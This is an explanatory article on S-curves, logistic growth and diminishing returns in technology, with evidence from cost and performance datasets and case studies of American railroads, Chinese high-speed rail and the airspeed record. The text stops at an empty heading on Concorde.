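# S-curves and diminishing returns in technology, and whether they apply to AI research

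## What do "S-curve" and "diminishing returns" mean?

An S-curve is a graph of something that rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. Economists and forecasters have drawn such curves for the spread of seed corn, the growth of wind power and the performance of chip-making equipment. Diminishing returns means that each further unit of effort yields less improvement than the one before. People who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) can go on improving at its recent pace tend to cite both ideas, since the upper part of an S-curve usually does show diminishing returns. But a field with diminishing returns may have no ceiling in view, and it can keep advancing just as fast for decades if it puts more effort into each advance.

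### One shape, three graphs

The term covers three graphs that look alike and measure different things.

One kind of S-curve plots adoption against time: the share of farmers, households or firms that use an invention each year. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid seed corn in the United States, by state and by district, and described each place with three numbers: when adoption began, how fast it went, and the level at which it stopped. Griliches (1960) later reported the same shape for farm machines such as corn pickers and balers, and pointed to a similar pattern in doctors' use of new drugs. The curve has this shape largely because of how news travels. Early on there are few users to learn from, and later there are few non-users left to persuade. The ceiling is a limit of the market, because no more than 100% of farmers can plant a seed, however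 good the seed becomes.

Real adoption is often less regular than a smooth S-curve. Jakhmola's *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* describes wind and solar power as growing erratically at first, accelerating briefly until they supply about 3% of electricity, and then growing at a fairly steady pace for a long time.

"S-curve" can also describe a plot of performance against time, where the vertical axis measures how good the technology is, such as an aircraft's speed or the number of transistors on a chip. Forecasters fit a curve to past values and extend it. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated trends this way and found that growth curves, which include S-curves, had stayed popular over the previous decade. Some S-curves are not based on measurements. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting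 methods, includes one for the history of music, with a vertical axis that could be "public appreciation", and argues that such qualitative curves can be accurate. They may be suggestive, but it is hard to see what observation would refute one.

In 1986 Richard Foster, a management consultant, popularized a version of the S-curve whose horizontal axis is the effort firms have put into the technology so far, in money or working hours. In his account, early research brings little improvement because people are still learning and most of what they try fails. Once they find out what works, each dollar brings a large gain, until the technology nears a physical limit and the gains shrink. For example, the second law of thermodynamics limits the fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work, so each further gain in efficiency costs more as engineers get close to that limit. Schilling and Esmundo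 (2009), in *Technology S-curves in renewable energy alternatives*, hold that performance plotted against effort "most often" takes this shape, and they used it to compare the payoff from investing in rival energy technologies. Whether data on actual technologies support "most often" is a separate question.

Foster's graph of performance against money spent is easy to confuse with a graph of performance against time, and confusing them causes errors in both directions. Suppose a technology has entered the flat part of Foster's curve while its makers double their research budget every few years. Performance flattens relative to spending but may keep rising over time as before. Or suppose a government cuts the budget of a young technology. Performance then levels off over time, though the technology is far from its limit.

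### The logistic function

The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic function, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised in the 1830s and 1840s as a model of population growth:

P(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here P(t) is the level at time t, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. L is the ceiling, which P approaches but never reaches. k is the initial growth rate, the proportional rate at which P grows while it is still tiny compared with L. t0 is the midpoint, the date at which P is half of L. It is also the inflection point, where the curve stops steepening and starts to flatten.

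*Electricity in international comparison* (2025) illustrates the spread of generating technologies with a ceiling of 100 and a growth rate of 0.1. With those values, and a midpoint in year 50, the formula gives:

| Year | Level | Points gained in the last ten years | Percentage growth in the last ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | – | – |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 169% |
| 20 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 164% |
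| 30 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 151% |
| 40 | 26.9 | 15.0 | 126% |
| 50 | 50.0 | 23.1 | 86% |
| 60 | 73.1 | 23.1 | 46% |
| 70 | 88.1 | 15.0 | 20% |
| 80 | 95.3 | 7.2 | 8% |
| 90 | 98.2 | 2.9 | 3% |

When growth slows depends on whether it is measured in points or percentages, as the two right-hand columns show. In points, growth speeds up until year 50 and then slows, but in percentages it slows from the start, because the proportional growth rate equals k × (1 − P/L), and P/L only rises. At the midpoint the rate is half of k. The fall is slight for the first twenty years. Exponential growth with no ceiling would give 172% every decade, and a forecaster with noisy data could hardly tell that from 169% or 164%. On a logarithmic axis, where steady percentage growth makes a straight line, the early logistic curve looks straight, and the bend shows only once the technology has a large part of its market.

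The logistic function is also symmetric, so its growth slows down in the same way it sped up. Real technologies need not follow this pattern. Other S-shaped curves have their inflection points elsewhere, such as the Gompertz curve, whose inflection point is at about 37% of the ceiling.

### Diminishing returns, with and without a slowdown

In economics textbooks, returns diminish when a producer adds more of one input, holds the rest fixed, and gets less extra output from each addition. Total output still rises, and the definition doesn't require a ceiling. If performance grows with the square root of total effort, then 1 unit of effort gives a performance of 1, 4 units give 2, and 9 units give 3. Each step takes more effort than the last (1, 3, then 5 units), but enough effort will reach any level of performance. Many technologies have a similar cost curve. *Technological improvement rate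 estimates for all technologies* (2020) notes that their cost falls as a power law of cumulative production, which means that each doubling of everything made so far cuts the cost by the same percentage, but takes twice as much production as the previous doubling.

Applying the idea to research requires measuring the input, research effort, which is the amount of research people do. Counting researchers is a crude measure, so *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This removes the effect of wage inflation and gives less weight to less able researchers, assuming they earn less. Research productivity is the percentage growth of the output divided by research effort, or roughly the growth per researcher.

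Three invented technologies show how rising costs, slowing progress and a ceiling can occur separately or together:

| Technology | Performance in years 0, 10, 20 and 30 | Growth per decade | Researchers in each decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 200, 400, 800 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100, 300, 900 |
| B | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 100%, 50%, 33% | 100, 50, 33 |
| C | 100, 150, 175, 187.5 | 50%, 17%, 7% | 100, 100, 100 |

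Technology A's performance doubles every decade, but each doubling takes three times as many researchers as the one before. Performance data alone would not show this problem. Technology B's growth slows because its researchers are leaving. Each remaining researcher still adds one percentage point of growth per decade, as at the start. Only technology C has a ceiling. Its performance approaches 200, and the remaining gap halves every decade.

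Computer chips have behaved like technology A. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern called Moore's Law. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the research effort behind it rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant 35% a year, compounded continuously, rather than measuring growth each year. On that assumption, research productivity fell by the same factor of 18, or 6.8% a year on average. A chart of transistor counts on a logarithmic scale would have shown a straight line for more than forty years.

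Whether research appears to be getting harder can depend on whether progress is measured in percentages or absolute amounts. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment from an American economics think tank, calls it "rather odd" to treat exponential growth as the baseline. After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds more than 30 million times as many transistors as the first. Even with 18 times as many researchers, that is nearly two million times as many transistors added per researcher. Both ways of measuring are correct. Percentages suit forecasting better because technology forecasts usually come as doubling times, but "research is getting harder" then means "harder per doubling". Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

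### Three claims that need different evidence

When someone says that a field is running into diminishing returns, the remark can mean any of these:

1. **Each advance costs more.** To support this, one needs a record of effort alongside the record of output.
2. **Progress is slowing.** Output over time is enough to settle this, provided everyone agrees on the measure and on whether to count in points or percentages.
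3. **A ceiling is near.** Past data alone rarely establish this. It takes some reason to expect a limit, such as a physical law, and an estimate of how far off the limit lies.

A nearby ceiling implies a slowdown and, if the research force is constant or growing, rising costs. The reverse does not hold. Technology A has rising costs but no slowdown, and technology B has a slowdown but no ceiling and no rise in the cost of a percentage point. Yet writers often offer evidence of rising costs as though it established a nearby ceiling. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, makes the related point that Bloom and colleagues' work examines what the usual yearly progress now costs and leaves aside the long argument over whether progress has stagnated.

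### How a series of S-curves can add up to steady growth

A ceiling usually applies to a particular way of doing things. For example, propeller aircraft and jets have different top speeds. A family of methods with its own potential and limits is usually called a paradigm. When progress within one paradigm levels off, engineers may move to the next.

Suppose three paradigms have ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000, reach their midpoints in years 10, 30 and 50, and share an initial growth rate of 0.3 a year. In year 20 the first paradigm is at 9.5, almost at its ceiling, while the second has reached only 4.7. The second overtakes it about three years later. If users always pick the best paradigm available, the performance they get at ten-year intervals from year 10 is 5, 9.5, 50, 95, 500 and 953. Overall performance therefore grows tenfold every twenty years, or about 12% a year, in alternating lulls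 and surges, even though each paradigm's own curve levels off.

Successive S-curves add up to exponential growth only if each new ceiling is a fixed multiple of the last. If ceilings rose by a fixed amount, to 10, 20 and 30, percentage growth would shrink. Each new paradigm also has to arrive in time, and no law guarantees that there will be one. *Forecasting* describes a large S-curve that breaks down into a cascade of smaller ones. In that picture, the cascade itself has a ceiling.

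Whether progress appears to hit a ceiling therefore depends on whether one looks at a single product or a whole field. According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, researchers who reported S-curves often studied components or single product generations, whereas the long-run trend of a field follows the best performance achieved by any firm or design. For example, the performance of the optical equipment that prints circuits onto chips appeared to flatten, but Rebecca Henderson, who studied the industry, concluded in 1995 that the flattening did not last.

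New paradigms can keep growth steady, but sustaining that growth can still take more and more research. Bloom and colleagues considered the possibility that returns diminish within each product line while the economy avoids diminishing returns overall by inventing new product lines, from steam power to electricity to the semiconductor. They found that research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and productivity growth across the economy had not risen with it.

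### Compute, training and algorithmic progress

In AI, the technology that improves is the model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures its errors, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. For language models, the longest-established stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Later stages train it further, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems.

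Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Algorithmic progress means better methods and data that reach the same performance with less compute. If a new method needs 10^24 FLOP to match a model that used to take 2 × 10^24, algorithmic progress has halved the compute needed.

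A developer can improve a model by buying more compute, finding better methods, or both, and returns may diminish for one approach but not the other. Compute is used both to make the product and to do research. The final training run produces the model, but researchers first test ideas in many smaller runs. The compute for those experiments counts as research effort, along with the researchers' own work.

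## Do measured technologies follow S-curves?

Foster and later writers such as Schilling and Esmundo expected the performance of most technologies to follow an S-curve as firms put more effort into them. Researchers have since checked records of performance and cost and found only patchy support for this. Many technologies improved in irregular steps, and the costs of many others fell at a roughly steady percentage rate throughout the records. Few of these studies tested Foster's exact curve, which plots performance against effort, because records of research effort are rare. Most researchers plotted performance against time, or cost against the number of units made.

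### Disk drives and the belief in a limit

In two 1992 papers, the business scholar Clayton Christensen used the history of disk-drive technology to examine whether the S-curve could help managers plan new technology. He concluded that improvement had levelled off partly because engineers believed there was a limit, and that they took the levelling as evidence of that limit.

For example, engineers at one company might decide that a type of recording head has little room left to improve. If they move people and money to its successor, the old head stops improving and the company's curve flattens where they predicted. Engineers elsewhere who don't accept the forecast may keep improving the same head. Disk-drive firms also got past supposed limits by fitting new components, so the drive kept improving after one of its parts had stopped.

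Foster concluded from his curves that newcomers who adopt the next technology tend to beat established firms that defend the old one, which he called the attacker's advantage. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen found this advantage when newcomers rearranged the parts of a drive, but not when they introduced a better part. The study covers a single industry, so it cannot show how often a technology stops improving because people predicted it would. It does show that a plateau in performance is weak evidence of a physical limit unless we also know whether people were still trying to improve the technology.

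### Irregular steps

In a 2005 study of competing technologies in several industries, the marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that performance improved in irregular steps more often than along a single smooth S-curve. For example, they describe in a later paper how gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost twenty years, gas-discharge lamps improved substantially and retook the lead, so anyone fitting an S-curve during the pause would have wrongly concluded that they had reached their limit.

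In computer monitors, liquid-crystal displays first passed cathode-ray tubes in screen resolution in 1996, fell behind for a few years, and pulled ahead for good in 2001. The usual drawing of successive S-curves shows the new technology overtaking the old one only once. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) report this history in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, where they also test S-curves directly against other shapes.

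They gathered records for technologies in six markets: lighting, printers, monitors, computer memory, data transfer and car batteries. In each market they chose the attribute that mattered most to buyers, such as the light a lamp gives per watt of electricity, and recorded the best value among products on sale each year. This gave them 25 usable technologies and 804 yearly observations. They then set aside the last five years of each record, fitted several formulas to the earlier data, and compared the forecasts with what had happened. Their own formula, Step And Wait, treats progress as jumps of varying size separated by waits of varying length.

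| Formula | Shape | Error for the median technology |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Steady percentage growth | 0.45 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 |
| No change | Flat line | 0.24 |
| Step And Wait | Irregular jumps | 0.20 |

The Bass formula comes from marketing, where it describes how a new product spreads by word of mouth. The S-curves were more accurate than the exponential, but a forecast of no improvement at all would have been more accurate than either. When Sood and colleagues added background information, such as the year of introduction and the number of competing technologies, the exponential and the logistic scored almost the same, at 0.30 and 0.31, and Step And Wait improved to 0.13. In that version, the logistic was best or joint best for five of the 25 technologies, the exponential for one and Step And Wait for ten.

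This is a poor result for the S-curve, though the test probably favors the step model. The researchers counted only products on sale, so a year without a new record-holder counts as a year without progress, even if laboratories were making some. They acknowledge that they assumed no minor improvements between steps. Five years is also a short window for technologies such as the incandescent bulb, whose record begins in 1879. In that time, the upper end of an S-curve may differ very little from a flat line. On a percentage measure of error, Step And Wait with background information merely tied with the exponential, logistic and Gompertz formulas.

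Exponential laws did badly too. Engineers often quote a doubling time of 13 months for the density of data on hard drives, a rule named after Mark Kryder of the disk-drive maker Seagate. Sood and colleagues found that magnetic storage took 28 months to double over the period they covered.

### Moore-type and Wright-type laws

People who forecast costs mostly use two formulas, and neither of them levels off at a limit. One generalizes Moore's Law from transistor counts to the cost of any product. It assumes that the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage every year:

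C(t) = C0 × exp(−m × t)

C0 is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and m is the rate of decline.

The other formula goes back to Theodore Wright, who studied airplane manufacturing in 1936. He found that the cost of a particular airplane design fell as a power of the number built. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, Wright looked only at better manufacturing of a fixed design and not at improvement through new designs. Later researchers applied his formula much more widely:

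C(Q) = C1 × Q^(−w)

Q is cumulative production, the number of units made so far, and C1 is the cost of the first unit. The exponent w sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) call this factor the progress ratio in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*.

A hypothetical solar panel with a progress ratio of 80%, so that w is about 0.32, costs $100 when the industry has made 1,000 panels. At 2,000 panels it costs $80, at 4,000 it costs $64, and at 8,000 about $51. After ten doublings, at roughly a million panels, it costs about $11. Returns diminish throughout, since the first $20 saving took 1,000 extra panels and the next $16 took 2,000. But the formula lets the cost keep falling toward zero, so the number of panels a dollar buys can grow without limit. A real panel cannot cost less than its raw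 materials for long, so a forecaster who uses either formula has to add a minimum cost separately.

McNerney and colleagues offer one reason why costs might behave this way. In their simple model, a technology's cost eventually falls as a power of the number of innovations people have tried. Each further cut of the same percentage then takes more attempts than the one before, but further cuts always remain possible.

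*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that both laws can hold at once if cumulative production grows exponentially. Suppose the total number of panels produced doubles every three years. The 20% cut then also comes every three years, which is 7.2% a year, so the panel follows a Moore-type law as well as Wright's. In symbols, w = m/g, where g is the growth rate of cumulative production. Here m is 0.074 and g is 0.231, so w is again 0.32.

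The two laws give different predictions once production stops growing. If the factories settle at 1,600 panels a year once the total has reached 8,000, the next 20% cut takes five years, the one after it ten, and the one after that twenty. Plotted against time, the cost would seem to be approaching a floor. The slowdown would come from flat production rather than the physics of the panel, and a surge in demand would make the cost fall quickly again.

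### Sixty-two cost records

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran the largest early comparison of these formulas, covering 62 technologies, from transistors and aluminium to beer. They collected between 10 and 39 years of annual data on each technology and measured progress as the fall in inflation-adjusted unit cost. They tested six formulas, including Moore's, Wright's and one in which cost depends only on the current year's output. They tested them by hindcasting, which means they fitted each formula to the data up to some past year and scored its forecasts of later costs. They repeated this for every possible starting year.

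Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast accuracy varied little between formulas and about ten times as much between technologies. Nagy and colleagues concluded that the two laws performed almost equally well because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

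Other forecasters have made the Moore-type law more realistic by adding chance. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes work by Farmer and Lafond, who in 2016 modelled the costs of 53 technologies as random walks with drift. Each year's cost is the previous year's cost changed by the usual percentage, then moved up or down by a random amount. The model has no term that slows progress as a technology approaches a limit.

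This is weaker evidence against S-curves than it first appears, because none of the six formulas Nagy and colleagues compared was an S-curve. They showed that costs fell at fairly steady percentage rates over one to four decades, but costs would do the same in the early part of an S-curve. Their margins of error also leave room for costs to level off. From data ending in 2009, they forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The cost could level off at 3 cents and still be well within that range. However, if technologies commonly ran into limits within a few decades, we would expect more of the 62 records to flatten, whereas Nagy and colleagues report a strong tendency towards constant exponential rates. They also cite evidence that improvement in information technologies had sped up over long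 periods.

### How the choice of measure makes an S

Some measures have a ceiling built in. A machine that sorts parcels cannot send more than 100% of them to the right place, so a graph of its success rate must flatten if the machine keeps improving. Suppose engineers quadruple the odds of a correct delivery with each new version:

| Version | Odds of a correct delivery | Success rate | Points gained | Errors per 1,000 parcels |
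|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 16 | 5.9% | – | 941 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 20.0% | 14.1 | 800 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 30.0 | 500 |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 80.0% | 30.0 | 200 |
| 5 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 14.1 | 59 |
| 6 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 4.4 | 15 |

The success rate follows an exact S-curve, while the odds grow exponentially. Rearranging the formula from the previous section gives P / (L − P) = exp(k(t − t0)), so any logistic curve becomes exponential when the vertical axis shows the level reached divided by the gap that remains. From version 5 to version 6, the success rate rises by only 4.4 points, but the postal service has about a quarter as many lost parcels.

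Some such ceilings are real, though. An electric motor that goes from 95% to 97.5% efficiency wastes half as much of its electricity as before, but its owner's bill falls by less than 3%, because the owner pays for all the electricity, not just the waste. For the owner, then, the flattening is real. Light per watt also has a physical limit. No lamp can give more than 683 lumens (the unit of visible light) per watt, and the limit for white light is lower. The price of an hour's light also depends on the cost of the lamp and of electricity, so it can keep falling after efficiency levels off. Prices and speeds often have no known limit near enough to matter to a forecaster, though for some machines they do.

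Progress on a measure can also flatten because buyers have begun to care about something else. Before liquid-crystal displays, makers of cathode-ray monitors competed mainly on resolution. The new displays were compact, and Sood and colleagues suggest that old technologies improve more slowly on their original measure once customers want something new. A single measure doesn't capture such changes. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in cost, since a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from one sold separately decades ago.

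### Which curves people choose to draw

Most well-known S-curves describe technologies that had already clearly levelled off when someone drew the graph. People who want to illustrate the pattern pick technologies with a slow start, a fast middle and a flat end, so they tend to leave out technologies that are still improving. Even a hundred such examples would show only that technologies can follow an S-curve, not what fraction do, and would help little with a technology whose future is unknown.

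Exponential laws have a similar weakness. Sood and colleagues complain that people have applied Moore's law to almost anything that makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, without specifying the slope in advance. Large databases reduce this problem but have gaps. Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data, and few of those had seen a large fall in annual output. Products that failed early would rarely have such a record. Forecasts tested on later data are better evidence than curves fitted afterwards, but they apply best to technologies like those in the sample.

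### Where the S-curve holds up

The case for an S-curve is strongest for adoption, because a market has a limited number of buyers. But adoption does not always follow a smooth S-curve, as the uneven growth of wind and solar power shows.

The case for an S-curve in the performance of a single design is plausible but weaker. A design has fixed working principles, and those can impose a limit that refinement can't remove. A filament bulb, for example, makes light by heating a wire, which gives off most of its energy as heat. But a design may approach its limit in jumps. By the estimates of Sood and colleagues, a typical step for the incandescent bulb raised its light per watt by about 12% and came after a wait of almost twenty years. Their contest between formulas tested single technologies, and the logistic formula rarely won.

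The S-curve fits worst when applied to a whole function such as lighting or computing, because people can find new ways to perform the function. Sood and colleagues estimated that the light-emitting diode typically improved in steps of about 40%, after waits of less than four years. Someone who fitted an S-curve to filament bulbs and treated its ceiling as the limit of electric light would have underestimated how far lighting could improve, even though the ceiling was correct for the bulbs.

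## How did railroads and aircraft reach their limits?

The United States railroad network stopped growing in 1916, and the official airspeed record has stood since 1976. But American railroads cut their costs long after the network began to shrink, and airlines kept making flights cheaper after they stopped making them faster. The limits on growth and speed also had different causes. Physics limited how fast propeller aircraft could fly, while legal restrictions and a shortage of paying customers held back railroads and supersonic airliners.

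### The length of the American network

*Route miles* measure the length of a railroad's lines, so a mile of double track counts once. The figures below for 1880 and 1890 come from Cain's *Road mileage operated by railroads*, and the exact figure for 1916 comes from RailServe.com's *U.S. Railroad Route Miles and Revenue*. The rest come from *Rail Track Mileage and Number of Class I Rail Carriers*, a short history of the American network.

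| Year | Route miles | Miles added per year since previous row | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 3,000 | – | – |
| 1860 | 30,000 | 1,350 | 12.2% |
| 1880 | 82,146 | 2,600 | 5.2% |
| 1890 | 158,037 | 7,600 | 6.8% |
| 1916 | 254,037 | 3,700 | 1.8% |
| 1950 | 224,000 | −900 | −0.4% |
| 2000 | 144,500 | −1,600 | −0.9% |

Railroad mileage roughly followed an S-curve up to 1916. Percentage growth was highest at the start, and companies added the most miles per year in the 1880s. The logistic function does not describe the long decline that followed.

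Grübler (1990), in *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures*, fitted logistic curves to railways in several countries. His American curve has its midpoint in 1891 and takes 54.5 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, which corresponds to an initial growth rate k of about 0.08 a year. The ceiling is about 327,000 miles. By his count the network actually peaked at 300,000 miles in 1929, so the curve came within 9%. (His count is higher than the one in the table, probably because it includes some second tracks.)

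This is less impressive than it sounds, because Grübler used data up to 1920, when the network had almost finished growing. Other ways of fitting the same logistic formula overestimated the ceiling by 2% to 14%. The Gompertz curve fit the past data about as closely but overestimated the ceiling by 65% to 83%. In Britain, however, the Gompertz curve described the full history better than the logistic, partly because official statistics left out the early private railways at mines.

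A forecaster in 1890 would have had even less evidence to work with. By Cain's figures, railroad mileage grew by 62% between 1872 and 1881 and by 70% between 1881 and 1890. No logistic curve can pass through those three points, because percentage growth on a logistic curve always falls. Yet 1890 is almost exactly the midpoint of the curve Grübler fitted a century later. Cain's figures cover only railroads that reported their earnings, so better reporting may explain part of the rise.

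Grübler also projected the decline into the future, but warned that this was speculative. He gave a 90% probability that the American network would end up between zero and 54,300 miles. His curve implies a loss of about 20% between 2000 and 2010, but the network lost only about 4%, which left about 139,000 miles. *Rail Track Mileage* gives 93,150 miles for 2020, though that figure seems to cover only the largest companies.

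### Why companies stopped building

Grübler points out that cars mainly replaced horses until the end of the 1930s, and by then the railroads had already stopped expanding. Competition from cars and trucks therefore doesn't explain the halt well. He argues instead that steam-age technology as a whole had exhausted its potential, but this comes close to restating that growth had ended.

A simpler explanation is that railroads had run out of profitable routes to build. In 1925 the United States had 38 kilometers of railway for every 10,000 people, about four times as much as Germany. Long distances explain some of the difference, but each line still needed enough traffic to pay for itself.

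Regulation made this harder. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroad rates, and *Rail Track Mileage* associates growing regulation with the end of expansion. The commission alone can't have ended it, since companies added another 96,000 miles between 1890 and 1916. But Congress tightened the law on rates in 1906 and 1910, shortly before mileage peaked, and price caps make marginal routes less worth building.

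Competition from roads and aircraft explains the railroads' later decline much better. Railroads abandoned more than 16,000 miles during the Depression of the 1930s, when trucks were already taking short-haul freight. After the Second World War, passengers left for cars and planes. The number of scheduled passenger trains fell from about 2,000 a day in 1950 to 200 in the 1990s.

### Slow trains and cheaper freight

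Train speeds in the United States followed a different timeline from track mileage. According to *Rail Track Mileage*, they improved little between 1915 and 1950, when railroads still dominated long-distance transport. Engineers still had new technology to introduce. By Grübler's estimate, diesel locomotives went from 10% to 90% of American rail transport in about twelve years around 1950. They replaced steam but did not start a new era of fast passenger travel.

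The productivity of freight railroads picked up again much later. By the 1970s, heavily regulated companies were neglecting their tracks and going bankrupt, and in the five years before 1980 freight rates rose by almost 3% a year after inflation. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 then let railroads set most of their own prices, sign private contracts with customers and abandon unprofitable lines more easily. *The Staggers Act of 1980* (2025), a fact sheet from the Association of American Railroads, reports that inflation-adjusted revenue per ton-mile (one ton carried one mile) was 44% lower in 2024 than in 1981, an average fall of 1.3% a year.

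The trade association has an interest in crediting deregulation, and researchers disagree about how much credit it deserves. *Impacts of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980*, by the US Congress's auditors at the GAO, attributes the railroads' cost-cutting "at least partially" to the act. Martland's *Productivity Improvements in the U.S. Rail Freight Industry, 1980-2010* finds that the largest railroads halved their real cost per ton-mile between 1980 and 2008, but rejects deregulation as the main reason. The gains were largest for trains carrying a single bulk cargo, double-stacked containers, and large long-distance shipments in specialized cars.

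Price per ton-mile also exaggerates the improvement somewhat. If a railroad carries more coal over long distances and fewer small mixed loads, its average price falls even if it gets no better at carrying either. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, a study by the federal regulator found that the price also leaves out some costs that railroads had shifted onto their customers. The regulator still concluded that efficiency was the key factor in the lower rates.

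Even with these corrections, rail freight still had room to improve after the stagnation of the 1970s. The limit it had reached was partly political, and Congress could raise it by changing the law. Later gains have been slower but have not stopped. The network reached its greatest length more than a century ago, yet *STB Reports 1.5% US Rail Productivity for 2020-2024* gives the regulator's latest proposed estimate of productivity growth as 1.5% a year.

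### High-speed rail in China

In 1990 Grübler thought developing countries were unlikely to build railways on anything like the scale that industrialized countries had. He left open whether fast trains such as France's would revive rail travel. China has since built a rail network that bears on both questions.

China's high-speed rail network began with one line, opened for the 2008 Olympics, and its trains now routinely run at 350 km/h, according to Space Daily's *China's high-speed rail network now stretches more than 50,000 kilometres* (2026). The state newspaper People's Daily, in *High-speed rail's rapid rise rolls on* (2026), reports that high-speed lines grew from 37,900 km to 50,400 km between 2021 and 2025, within a total rail network of 165,000 km. The total network gives China about 1.7 km of railway per 100 square kilometers. Grübler's average for the main industrialized countries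 in 1986 was 1.4, though the thinly covered Soviet Union pulled it down. Per person, China still has far less railway than those countries had then, about 1.2 km per 10,000 people compared with 7.1.

High-speed rail was a new S-curve, in the terms of the first section, and it shows that passenger rail as a whole could still grow after the older networks had shrunk. It needed new tracks, electric trains and a government willing to pay, so its success is weak evidence of what the old American network could have done.

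The new network's growth is slowing too. It expanded by almost 6% a year between 2021 and 2025, but the plan for 60,000 km by 2030 implies about 3.5% a year. Singh (2026), in *China bets big on high-speed rail*, reports concern about heavy debt and low profitability, so money may limit the network before engineering does. The government still plans to run commercial trains at 400 km/h by 2030, according to Global Times' *China to advance 400-km/h rail technology, expand network in 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

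### The airspeed record

The official record for the fastest crewed aircraft rose almost 90-fold in seventy years. These are some of the steps:

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston and propeller | 41 |
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston and propeller | 204 |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Piston and propeller | 429 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston and propeller | 755 |
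| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 |

Wartime secrecy explains the gap between 1939 and 1945. In October 1941 a German rocket plane reached 1,004 km/h, but the public was not told. Secrecy could also explain some of today's standstill, although nobody has shown that it does.

As a propeller's blade tips approach the speed of sound, shock waves form, drag rises steeply, and extra engine power yields little extra thrust. The tips travel faster than the aircraft because they spin while moving forward. At an aircraft speed of 755 km/h, or 210 meters per second, a tip circling at 250 meters per second moves through the air at √(210² + 250²), or about 326 meters per second. Sound travels at about 340 meters per second near the ground.

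The 1939 speed record for piston-engined planes stood for thirty years. In 2017 a modified wartime fighter reached 855 km/h, a gain of only 13% in 78 years. Engineers had mostly moved on to jets, so the plateau is partly due to reduced effort, as in Christensen's account of disk drives. But racing pilots kept trying to go faster, and physics gives a separate reason to expect a limit.

Jets avoid the problem with blade tips but run into heat. Air that an engine slows down and compresses gets hotter, and its temperature rises with the square of the aircraft's speed:

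T_total = T × (1 + 0.2 × M²)

T is the temperature of the surrounding air, measured from absolute zero, and M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. At high altitude, T is about 217 kelvin, or −56 °C. At the SR-71's record speed, about Mach 3.3, the incoming air reaches roughly 420 °C before any fuel burns. At Mach 5 it would reach about 1,030 °C. The turbine can withstand only so much heat, so the hotter the incoming air, the less energy the fuel can safely add and the less thrust the engine produces.

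Aircraft with other kinds of engines have flown faster. The X-15, a crewed rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed X-43A, whose engine had no turbine, reached 10,870 km/h in 2004. Neither qualified for the record, which is for crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines. So the 1976 record is near a practical limit for turbine engines but well below the fastest speed aircraft can reach.

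Growth in the airspeed record had already slowed before 1976. The record rose by 6.3% a year between 1945 and 1965, but by only 6% in total over the next eleven years. The SR-71, which set the 1976 record, had first flown in 1964. If the earlier pace had continued, the record would have reached the speed of a satellite in low orbit, about 28,000 km/h, around the year 2000. Growth at that rate had to end, but the speed at which it ended depended on what governments would pay for. The US Air Force retired the SR-71 for good in 1998 without replacing it with a faster crewed jet.

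### Concorde and the cost of speed

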